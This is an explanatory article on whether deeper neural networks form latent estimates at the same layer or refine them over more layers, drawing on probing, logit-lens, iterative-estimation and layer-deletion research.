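# How Network Depth Changes Where Models Form Their Estimates: Earlier Computation or Refinement Over More Layers

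## What does it mean for a layered network to form an estimate early or refine it?

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and its depth is the number of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a changed one. These intermediate numbers, called activations, often carry information that nobody supplied directly. For example, researchers can work out where every chess piece stands from the activations of a language model that has seen only the written moves of games. A value that researchers can recover in this way at a given layer is called a latent estimate.

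A deeper network could form its estimate after the same number of layers as a shallower one, leaving the remaining layers for other work. It could also form the estimate over more layers, in smaller steps. The difference matters for safety monitors that read a model's activations at a chosen layer while it runs, because a layer that worked in a 24-layer model may be the wrong one in a 48-layer model.

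### Layers that add to a running vector

Most large networks today use a design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Instead of replacing the vector it receives, each layer computes a correction and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f is the layer's own learned function. This design makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged. If the layer has no useful correction to make, training can push its weights toward zero, so that f returns roughly zero.

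Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one such vector for each token position. Each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention first adds information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network adds the result of processing each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

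Suppose that one direction in the residual stream represents whether a statement is true, and that the correct value is 1. Six layers might add 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 along that direction, forming the whole estimate at the third layer. They might instead add 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, refining it over all six layers. Both sequences satisfy the update equation and reach the same final value, so the equation alone does not determine which one a trained network will follow, although one line of theory treats each layer as a step of an iterative estimator.

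### Latent variables, probes and the logit lens

A latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but that the model never receives directly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers only to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The records do not list the board position after each move. But the position determines which moves are legal, and the players' skill influences which legal move comes next, so a model that estimates both will predict better.

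To find out whether a layer carries such an estimate, researchers train a probe, a small classifier whose input is that layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure a network at many points without changing it. Their probe has the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and softmax converts the result into probabilities. Karvonen trained one probe per square of the board, each choosing among 13 options (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours). The best set of probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in new games. Probes trained on a network with random weights reached 74.7%, so a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

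A layered network "forms" an estimate, in the sense used here, when it makes a quantity easy to read. When a probe does better at layer 10 than at layer 5, the layers in between have usually put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no later stage can hold more information about the answer than an earlier stage did. Alain and Bengio use the example of a photograph that may or may not contain a lion. The answer is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the pixels. A single token position in a transformer can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions, but the positions taken together cannot.

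A language model ends in an output head, which turns the last vector of the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that head to the vector at an earlier layer, with no extra training. After the words "The capital of France is", the lens might show common filler words at layer 10 of 30, a mix of city names at layer 20, and "Paris" from layer 25 on. It shows only what is relevant to the next token, and it can return nonsense at early layers, where the vectors are not yet in a form the output head can use. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) applied the lens to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found that the intermediate predictions start to approach the final ones around the middle of the network.

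### Within one model, and between models

For a single network, we can ask whether the estimate appears abruptly or improves over many layers. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict a picture's class at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier built from 16 residual blocks. (The class is what the network learns to output, so it is not strictly a latent variable, but the measurement works the same way.) The probes' error rate fell over many blocks, from 94% after block 1 to 77% after block 8, 57% after block 12 and 31% after block 16.

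The evidence from language is more mixed. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT, a text encoder from Google, for eight kinds of linguistic label. Information about syntax tended to concentrate in a few layers, while predictions for the harder cases of some semantic relations became correct gradually across nearly the whole network. An early estimate can also be wrong. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place. Once they can identify "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the label changes to an organisation, the sports team.

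To compare such curves, researchers usually use the formation layer, the first layer at which a probe reaches a stated fraction of its best accuracy. When accuracy improves gradually, the formation layer depends heavily on the fraction chosen. The best ResNet-50 probe is right 69% of the time. The class forms at block 11 if the threshold is 50% of that accuracy, at block 14 if it is 80%, and at block 16 if it is 90%. If the estimate appeared abruptly, all three thresholds would give nearly the same block.

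Whether an estimate forms abruptly or gradually in one network does not determine whether the formation layer changes in a deeper network. An abrupt estimate could form at layer 12 in a shallow model and at layer 24 in a deep one, and a gradual estimate could improve over the same layers in both.

### Three rules for where an estimate lands

If an estimate forms at layer 12 of a 24-layer model, there are three simple rules for where to look for it in a 48-layer model.

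| What stays the same | Formation layer in the 48-layer model | Where the 24 extra layers go |
|---|---|---|
| Layer index | 12 | All after the estimate |
| Relative depth | 24 | 12 before it, 12 after it |
| Distance from the output | 36 | All before the estimate |

A layer's index is its number counted from the input, and its relative depth is that number divided by the total number of layers. An estimate that forms at layer l in a model with L₁ layers would form, in a model with L₂ layers, at layer l if its index stays the same, at layer l × L₂/L₁ if its relative depth stays the same, or at layer L₂ − (L₁ − l) if its distance from the last layer stays the same.

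If the estimate forms at the same layer index, the deeper model has 36 layers left instead of 12, and could use them to compute something that the shallower model has no room for. If it forms at the same relative depth, the deeper model uses twice as many layers for every stage, which is what Csordás and colleagues mean by a "stretched out" version of the shallower model. If it forms at the same distance from the output, both models use the same number of layers to turn the estimate into an answer, and the deeper model uses all its added layers to reach the estimate.

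Besides looking at where the estimate forms, we can compare networks of different depths, as Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. If deeper networks stack new abstractions on top of old ones, a shallow and a deep network should have similar early activations at matching layer indices. If the extra layers only refine, each layer should make a smaller change in a deeper network. A real network may do some of both, with a few layers at each end keeping fixed functions while the number of layers between them grows.

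The wording in this literature can make it unclear which rule researchers mean. Tenney and colleagues reported a "stretching effect" between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, with each task concentrated at the same layers "relative to the top of the model". They explain in their appendix that they mean roughly the same relative position, which is the relative-depth rule, though the quoted phrase could also describe a fixed distance from the output.

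Estimates near either end of the network make it hard to distinguish all three rules. For an estimate at layer 22 of 24, the predictions for a 48-layer model are 22, 44 and 46, and a probe experiment is unlikely to separate the last two. For an estimate at layer 2, the predictions are 2, 4 and 26, and the first two are just as close. The best test uses estimates from the middle of the network and two models that differ a lot in depth. The models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) have between 28 and 34 layers. Layer 24 is 86% of the way through one of them and 71% of the way through another, so the paper reports positions as relative depth. But under the three rules, an estimate at layer 14 of 28 would be at layer 14, 17 or 20 of 34, and a different choice of threshold could easily shift the measured layer by as much as these predictions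 differ.

A network can also form an estimate early and keep refining it in later layers. Suppose probes on the 24-layer model reach 90% accuracy at layer 12 and 95% at layer 18, while on the 48-layer model they reach 90% at layer 12, 95% at layer 36 and 98% at layer 40. With a 90% threshold, the estimate forms at the same layer in both models, but with a 95% threshold it forms at the same relative depth, three-quarters of the way through each. The deeper model has a rough estimate just as early and then improves it over many more layers. A paper that reports only one of the two thresholds would show only part of this pattern.

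### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can show that a variable is decodable from a layer's activations, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that variable. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early work largely assumed they did. Activations can hold what the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which an earlier step needed but no later step uses.

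To test whether a model uses an estimate, researchers can change the activations, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes. Karvonen picked a piece that the chess model was about to move and subtracted the corresponding probe direction from the residual stream, without changing the text of the game. This edit raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%. The model's choice of move evidently depends on the board estimate that the probes detect.

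Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a different pattern in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. The model keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector that feeds the answer. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the same layer of another. If copying an activation from a two-object run into a one-object run changes the answer from one to two, that activation helps determine the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that vector changed the answer only in the final layers. For patches that contained objects, copying the vectors changed the answer in the middle layers, where probes read the count poorly, but had no effect in the final layers, where probes read it well.

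Even if a probe tracks something the model uses, it may rely on the wrong parts of it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations that a truth probe reads from Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%.

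Interventions also have faults. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that an edit may leave traces of the variable that the model can still recover, or may damage other properties correlated with it. Karvonen saw the second problem when deleting one pawn from the internal board made the other pawns less distinct.

An estimate therefore has a layer where it becomes readable and a layer where it starts to affect the output, and in the counting network these were several layers apart. The two layers may not shift in the same way when a network gets deeper, so probing one model and patching the other would not be a valid comparison.

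### Why size is not depth

Most evidence about depth comes from comparing models within one family, which developers usually release in several sizes. The larger models tend to have more layers, but they also have longer vectors (greater width) and often more training data. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion model on 4 trillion, the 12-billion on 12 trillion and the 27-billion on 14 trillion. If an estimate appears in a different place in the largest model than in the smallest, depth is only one possible cause.

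In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order, so differences between them do not come from the training data. Width still varies, and larger models are not always deeper. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, the 1-billion model 16, and the 1.4-billion model 24. Only the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models share a width. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) left out the 1-billion model, so it had no two models of equal width to compare and could not separate the effect of depth from that of width.

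*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) located the depth at which the internal directions for concepts such as sentiment and deception settle. The mean relative depth was 0.42 and 0.56 in the two 24-layer Pythia models, and 0.47 and 0.33 in the two 32-layer models. Models with the same number of layers thus differed by about 0.14, compared with a total fall of 0.22 from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. In the two models of equal width, which have 16 and 24 layers, the means were 0.59 and 0.56, or roughly layers 9 and 13. The relative-depth rule fits that pair best, but one pair is weak evidence when models with the same number of layers differ so much.

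Cleaner comparisons need models trained for the purpose. Karvonen's two chess models, with 8 and 16 layers, both have a width of 512 and were trained on the same games for the same number of passes. Depth is the only design choice that differs, though the deeper model also has twice as many parameters, 50 million instead of 25 million.

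## How can a stack of layers act as an iterative estimator?

An iterative algorithm starts from a rough guess and repeats the same update rule until the guess stops changing. For example, to find the square root of 2, we can start with x = 1 and repeatedly replace x with the average of x and 2/x, which gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Each step adds a correction to the current guess, just as each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the vector it receives. A stack of layers could therefore act as an iterative estimator, with each layer performing one step.

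If trained networks work this way, a deeper network could form the same estimate over more steps. This refinement hypothesis comes mostly from research on vision networks between 2010 and 2017, which is not direct evidence about today's language models.

### Turning an algorithm into a network

Researchers call it unrolling when they run an algorithm for a fixed number of steps and treat each step as a layer. Hauptmann and Öktem (2026), in *Learned iterative networks*, describe how to do it. The designer cuts the algorithm off after N steps, then replaces the hand-designed correction in each step with a function that training can adjust. In a simple residual form, the resulting N-layer network computes

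z(k) = z(k−1) + Λₖ(x, z(k−1)), for k = 1, …, N

Here x is the data, z(k) is the estimate after layer k, and Λₖ is the learned correction. The layers may share one set of weights, or each may have its own. Unrolled networks now work well for reconstructing medical scans, partly because they are small. An unrolled network for a two-dimensional scan needs about 100,000 parameters, while the first two layers of AUTOMAP, a general-purpose design, would need about 85 billion.

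The approach goes back to Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Sparse coding describes a patch of an image as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The code Z lists how much of each pattern to use, and most of its entries are zero. The best code minimises

½‖X − WZ‖² + α‖Z‖₁

where X is the patch and the columns of W are the patterns. The first term measures how badly the sum matches the patch. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which discourages the use of many patterns at once. A standard algorithm called ISTA starts with Z(0) = 0 and repeats one step:

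Z(k+1) = shrink(WₑX + S Z(k))

The matrix Wₑ = Wᵀ/L compares the patch with every pattern, and the matrix S = I − WᵀW/L makes similar patterns compete. L is a constant large enough to keep the algorithm stable. The shrink function moves every value toward zero by α/L, stopping at zero.

Suppose the dictionary has two similar patterns, each of length 1, with an inner product of 0.8, and the patch is an exact copy of the first pattern. With α = 0.2 and L = 2, the first step gives the code (0.4, 0.3), because the patch resembles both patterns. S then lowers each coefficient in proportion to the other. The code becomes (0.48, 0.29), then (0.52, 0.25), and reaches (0.71, 0.06) by the tenth step, approaching the best code, (0.8, 0). A single layer without S could not rule out the second pattern in this way, because it would compute each coefficient without regard to the other.

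In Learned ISTA (LISTA), Gregor and LeCun kept the form of this step but learned Wₑ, S and the amount of shrinking through training. They took 10-by-10-pixel patches of natural images, found the best code for each with a slower algorithm, and trained the network to reproduce that code after a fixed number of steps. With a dictionary of 100 patterns, the squared error was 3.29 with no corrections, 1.50 with one, 0.98 with three and 0.52 with seven. FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA with 100 patterns, and 35 steps with 400 patterns. LISTA improves so much per step because it only has to work on patches like those in its training data.

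A deeper LISTA network is therefore more accurate, but its early layers need not match those of a shallower one. Training fits the weights for a particular number of steps and scores only the final code. A seven-step network could have a worse estimate after its first step than a one-step network if that leads to a better final code. Gregor and LeCun also warn that the network may not converge on the best code if it runs for more steps than in training.

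Extra refinement does not always help the task that uses the estimate by much. Gregor and LeCun built a similar network from a different algorithm and used its codes to recognise handwritten digits. Going from 0 to 50 steps halved the code's error, from 1.07 to 0.51, but the share of misread digits fell only from 2.65% to 2.29%.

In LISTA, the designers chose both the quantity to estimate and the algorithm for estimating it. The designers of an ordinary image classifier choose neither. Even in an unrolled network, as Hauptmann and Öktem point out, the training task determines what the network computes, and the algorithm only serves as a blueprint for its structure. So the resemblance between a residual layer and a step of an algorithm does not tell us whether training produces an iterative estimator. (The comparison is more direct for tasks where the correct algorithm is known, such as belief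 propagation.)

### Successive layers as estimates of one feature

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of successive layers in a very deep residual network works on a single set of features. The first layer in the group produces a rough version, and the rest improve it. A common view in the mid-2010s was that each layer computes more abstract features than the one before, going from edges to shapes to objects. They argued that this view does not fit very deep residual networks, partly because removing or reordering their layers often does little damage.

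They call such a group a stage. In the image classifiers they studied, a stage is a run of residual blocks whose vectors all have the same size, and a separate projection changes the size between stages. In their view, the network moves to a more abstract level only at those projections.

The formal argument follows one feature through a stage. Let a(k) be the feature's value after block k, and let A be the value toward which it is converging. Both depend on the input picture. Greff and colleagues require every block to give an unbiased estimate of A, which means that the errors cancel out on average over all pictures:

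E[a(k) − A] = 0

An estimate can be much too high for one picture and much too low for another and still meet this condition. Because the condition holds for block k and also for block k−1, we can subtract one equation from the other, and A drops out:

E[a(k) − a(k−1)] = 0

A residual block computes a(k) = a(k−1) + F, where F is its correction. The difference between the two values is therefore F, and

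E[F] = 0

A block's corrections to a feature must average zero over the data. The block may add 0.3 for one picture and subtract 0.3 for another, but it cannot raise the feature for every picture.

So far nothing requires the estimates to get better. For that, the errors have to become smaller as well as cancel out. Greff and colleagues show how this could happen in a highway network, a close relative of the residual network. Each highway layer computes a new value H and mixes it with the old one:

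a(k) = T × H + (1 − T) × a(k−1)

The gate T is a number between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from its input. Suppose that H is also an unbiased estimate of A. Any mix whose weights add up to 1 is then unbiased too, so T affects only the variance of the error. If v_old and v_new are the error variances of the two estimates, and c is the covariance of their errors, the variance is smallest when

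T = (v_old − c) / (v_old + v_new − 2c)

If the errors are independent, c is 0. With an old variance of 1 and a new variance of 4, the best weight for the new estimate is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, so even a much noisier estimate improves the current one if its weight is small enough. If two more layers each supplied another independent estimate with a variance of 4, the combined variance would fall to 0.67 and then 0.57, while the best weights for the new estimates would fall to 0.17 and 0.14. Each additional layer would still reduce the variance, but by less than the layer before, and would change the estimate less.

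The benefit depends heavily on the old and new estimates having independent errors, which is hard to achieve in practice. A layer computes H from the same vector that holds the old estimate, so an error in the old estimate will often reappear in the new one. With a covariance of 0.5, the best weight in this example drops to 0.125 and the variance falls only to 0.94. With a covariance of 1, the best weight is zero. In this model, a new layer helps only if it adds information that the old estimate has not yet used, such as the values of other features or of neighbouring parts of the picture.

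To test their account, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 pictures through a trained 50-layer residual network and measured the estimation error after every block in its four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero. In each stage, the standard deviation of the error shrank from block to block, as expected if the blocks refine an estimate. The fourth stage did not fit the account because its values were too low on average. They thought this probably indicated a weakness in the architecture.

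The unbiased-estimator account fits worst in the fourth stage, the last three of the network's 16 blocks. This matters because Alain and Bengio found with probes that the picture's class becomes much easier to read near the end of the network.

Greff and colleagues also cite visualizations of what single units respond to. After the first block of the first stage, the nine image patches that most strongly activated one unit showed three light sources and six bright reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections. The unit seems to have kept responding to the same kind of feature while becoming more selective.

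### What a zero average leaves open

An average correction of zero is weak evidence of refinement. Suppose that each of four blocks adds either 1 or −1 to a feature, in a pattern unrelated to what the picture shows. The corrections average zero, and the gap between the current value and the final one shrinks because fewer steps remain. The gap's standard deviation is 2 before the first block, then 1.73, 1.41, 1 and 0 after each block in turn. This network would pass both parts of the test without estimating anything. The test cannot rule this out because A is the feature's final value, which need not correspond to any fact about the picture.

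Some refining processes would also fail the test. ISTA starts at zero, so if a coefficient is usually positive, the early estimates are too low and the corrections are positive on average. The average must be zero only under Greff and colleagues' definition of refinement, which requires estimates to be unbiased from the first block on. The low values in the fourth stage could mean that its blocks compute something new, or that they refine an estimate that starts too low.

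Greff and colleagues also found a task where adding corrections was not enough. They replaced the two highway layers in a small language model with four residual layers. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, rose from 79.1 to 91.3, almost as high as with ordinary layers that have no connection for copying their input (92.6). They suggest that the model sometimes has to replace a feature entirely, depending on the type of word, and that the highway gate makes this easier.

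### Corrections that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement without a target value for each feature. They ask whether each block moves the vector in a direction that lowers the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. If a block receives the vector h and adds a small correction F(h), then

Loss(h + F(h)) ≈ Loss(h) + F(h) · g

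where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss falls if the correction points against the gradient. For example, if g is (2, −1) and the correction is (−0.1, 0.1), their dot product is −0.3, so the loss falls by about 0.3. Applied to one block after another, the formula gives the final loss as roughly the loss at an early block plus the sum of all later dot products. Training lowers the final loss, so it encourages each block to take a small step downhill.

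Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They measured the cosine of the angle between each block's correction and the gradient, and found that it was negative for every block and more negative for later blocks. The alignment was weak but not due to chance. In ResNet-110, which has 54 residual blocks, the cosine for the last block was about −0.1, so only about 1% of the correction's squared length lies along the gradient. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative.

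A negative cosine also does not show that a block improves an existing estimate, because a block that computes a new and useful feature would lower the loss too. To separate the two kinds of work, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the length of each correction with the length of the vector that receives it. In a ten-block network that keeps its vectors the same size throughout, the first few blocks made large corrections, up to twice as long as the vector itself. Later corrections were much smaller, and most later blocks mattered little to the final accuracy. The researchers conclude that early blocks mainly build representations and later blocks mainly refine them. The contrast was weaker in ResNet-110, where separate layers change the size of the vector between stages and seem to build much of the representation.

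The ten-block network is the closer analogy to a transformer, whose residual stream also stays the same size from the first layer to the last. Greff and colleagues tie each new level of abstraction to a change in size, so their account alone would treat a whole transformer as one stage. The ten-block network suggests that a network can still build something new in its early layers without changing size. If a deeper network used as many layers for building as a shallower one and all its extra layers for refinement, its rough estimate would appear at the same layer and then improve over more layers. These experiments did not test that prediction.

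If the last block performs a general refining step, running it again should continue to improve the estimate. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded, so they added a factor to scale the block's output. With that change, the loss on the training images fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the loss on the test images rose. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a change of less than 10% in the predicted probability would change whether the answer was right. There were only about 51 of these images, so the gain was about five images in a test set of 10,000.

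### Layers that do not repeat one function

An iterative algorithm applies the same function at every step. Some networks do this by design, including looped language models and the vision transformer in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), which applies a single block repeatedly. In an ordinary residual network, each layer has its own weights, so the layers need not compute the same function.

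Jastrzębski and colleagues made the later blocks of ResNet-110 identical, from the fifth block of each stage onward, and the network did worse on both training and test images. Giving each repetition its own normalisation settings fixed most of the problem. The test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary version, which has three times as many parameters. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (29.94% compared with 27.54%). The later blocks evidently do similar work, but some of the differences between them are useful.

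Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte tested this more directly in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* (2024). They multiplied one number by 1.5 and another by 0.75, then trained a small residual network to recover the original numbers. A simple iterative algorithm can solve this task by comparing its prediction with the input and correcting part of the error at each step. The network's estimates approached the right answer as smoothly as the algorithm's did. But when they applied the last block again, the estimate moved past the answer and kept going. The same happened in a network with identical weights in every block, so repeating one function is not enough to make a network converge.

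They found similar behaviour in six copies of a 101-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The estimate improved smoothly within each stage, but accuracy fell when they ran the last block of a stage up to 16 more times. Training networks under a constraint that made them converge also raised the error rate in nearly every case. Ordinary residual networks may be accurate partly because they don't have to converge.

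If every layer applied the same step, as in a convergent algorithm, a deeper network would reach about the same estimate as a shallower one after the same number of layers, and its extra layers would barely change that estimate. If each block instead covers a share of a fixed total distance, a network with twice as many blocks could take steps half as long and reach its final estimate only at the end, so the refinement would be stretched over more layers.

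Newer work on vision transformers suggests that neighbouring layers may come close to repeating one function. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out that layers can have similar activations and still compute different things. They therefore built a substitute for a 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using only two or three distinct blocks and applying each several times in a row. They trained the substitute to reproduce the original's activations after every layer and its final output. It classified 81.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly with two blocks and 83.0% with three, compared with 84.5% for the original.

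The substitute imitates the network closely with a few repeated functions, but the original layers are not copies of one another. Each block in the substitute also receives a signal identifying the layer it is imitating, so its function changes somewhat with each repetition. Jacobs and colleagues could imitate untrained vision transformers even more closely than trained ones, so some of the similarity between layers comes from the architecture rather than from training.

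## What happens when layers are removed, skipped or reordered?

Removing a layer from a trained network should do little damage if the layer only refines an estimate, because later layers can continue from a slightly worse one. The damage should be much greater if the layer computes something that later layers need. Researchers have tested this by deleting or rearranging the layers of trained networks, often without further training. In a residual network, deleting a layer means setting its correction to zero, so that h(l+1) = h(l).

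### Deleting blocks from image classifiers

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared how a residual network of 54 blocks and a 15-layer VGG network classified CIFAR-10 images after losing a layer or block. VGG is an older design in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference unless that block changed the size of the vector, and even then the effect was modest.

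Deleting more blocks at random did more damage. The full network misclassified about 6% of images. Without 10 of its blocks it misclassified about 20%, and without 20 its performance dropped severely. Swapping more pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly. Many blocks therefore still worked when they ran in an order the network had never used in training.

To explain this, Veit and colleagues expanded the network's equation. With two blocks, the output is

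y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

In a residual network with two blocks, f₁ and f₂, information can reach the output by skipping both blocks, through f₁ only, through f₂ only, or through both. Each additional block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes. Deleting a block removes the half that pass through it. A VGG network has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks that route.

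Deletion mostly removes long routes. After the deletion of d blocks out of n, the share of routes through x blocks that survive is

C(n−d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. With 10 of 54 blocks gone, 34% of the routes through 5 blocks survive, but only about 0.04% of the routes through 27 blocks, the average length. Veit and colleagues also found that almost all of the training signal travels through routes of 5 to 17 blocks. When they trained a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active at each step, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training. They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of shallower networks whose predictions are combined.

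The routes share weights, and each block processes the sum of everything before it, so they are not really separate networks. But a long chain of steps seems unnecessary for this task. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports an error of 6.42% for a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. The similar errors do not show whether the two networks reach their answers in the same way.

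Some networks lose layers during training on purpose. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), each training step skips a random set of blocks. Block l of L stays active with probability

p(l) = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p(L))

With p(L) set to 0.5, the first block is almost always active during training and the last is active half the time. On average, about 40 of 54 blocks are active. At test time all the blocks run, and each correction is multiplied by the probability that its block was active during training. Training this way lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, but on ImageNet the error was slightly higher than with normal training (21.98% compared with 21.78%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the trained network acts as an ensemble of networks of different depths.

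With stochastic depth, any block may be missing during training, so no block can rely on the one before it. Veit and colleagues found that networks trained this way tolerated deletion only slightly better than ordinary ones. Ordinary training had already produced blocks that depended little on any single other block.

### Removing and rearranging layers in language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer.

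Models with more layers tolerated these changes better, perhaps partly because each layer does a smaller share of the computation. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, while the Pythia model of about the same size has 24 layers, so deleting one layer from GPT-2 XL removes about half as many parameters. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and probably makes the network more redundant.

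Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the context. Probes improve quickly there, even though the logit lens shows little progress toward the next token. From about the middle, layers turn these features into predictions, and the last few layers suppress unlikely candidates. A latent estimate would mostly form in the second stage. The researchers call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

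Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once. To choose which n consecutive layers to remove, they measured how much each such group rotates the residual stream:

d = (1/π) arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

The distance d is 0 if the vector leaves the group of layers pointing in the same direction as when it entered, and 0.5 if the two directions are at right angles. The researchers removed the group with the smallest distance, then trained the model briefly to repair the mismatch, a step they call healing.

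The models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The fall came after the removal of 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and about 20% in Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, could therefore lose more than 30 of them with little effect on its score. The layers whose removal had the least effect were usually deep ones, except for the very last.

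A group of layers that rotates the residual stream only slightly may still do something important, because the stream has thousands of dimensions and a change along one of them could carry a useful estimate. Which layers are removed also affects which abilities survive. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), removing deep layers seemed to better preserve performance on specific tasks, while removing middle layers better preserved the model's general ability to predict text.

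In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) kept the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B in place and changed how the middle ones ran, without retraining the model. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful, by median score across five tests.

| Change to the middle layers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All the layers receive the same input, the model averages their outputs, and the group runs three times |
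| Random order | The layers run in a shuffled sequence |
| Reverse order | The layers run from last to first |
| Parallel | As in looped parallel, but the group runs once |
| Skip | The layers do not run |
| Repeat | Copies of the centre layer replace all the others |

Shuffling the middle layers works better than skipping them, so they can evidently make useful contributions to vectors they never received in training. But they are not interchangeable. Repeating the centre layer is worse than skipping the whole group, because the repeated layer keeps changing the vector in ways that later layers cannot use.

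*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that small transformers trained to repeat a single block made predictions from tables of data about as well as those with six separate layers. Models can also be trained to choose the order of their layers. The model in *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) selects from a shared set of layers as it runs, and it uses different sequences for different languages and scripts.

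The parallel group worked best when it ran several times, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group. This may be partly because averaging the outputs of ten layers applies only a tenth of their combined correction, so the model needs about ten repetitions to apply all of it.

Sun and colleagues also compared Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Skipping the same fraction of layers did similar damage to all three, so the 80-layer model could skip two and a half times as many layers as the 32-layer model with about the same damage. We would expect this if the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, but it could also happen if larger models have more spare layers.

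### Several explanations for the same tolerance

Deleting a single layer can do little harm whether or not a network refines its estimate from layer to layer. Suppose the correct value is 1 and each of six layers refines the estimate by closing half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the network reaches 0.984 with all six layers and 0.969 with five. A network could instead average a noisy guess from each layer, and losing one guess in six would make the average only slightly less precise. It could also keep a spare copy, with one layer writing the whole value and a later layer writing it only if the first had failed.

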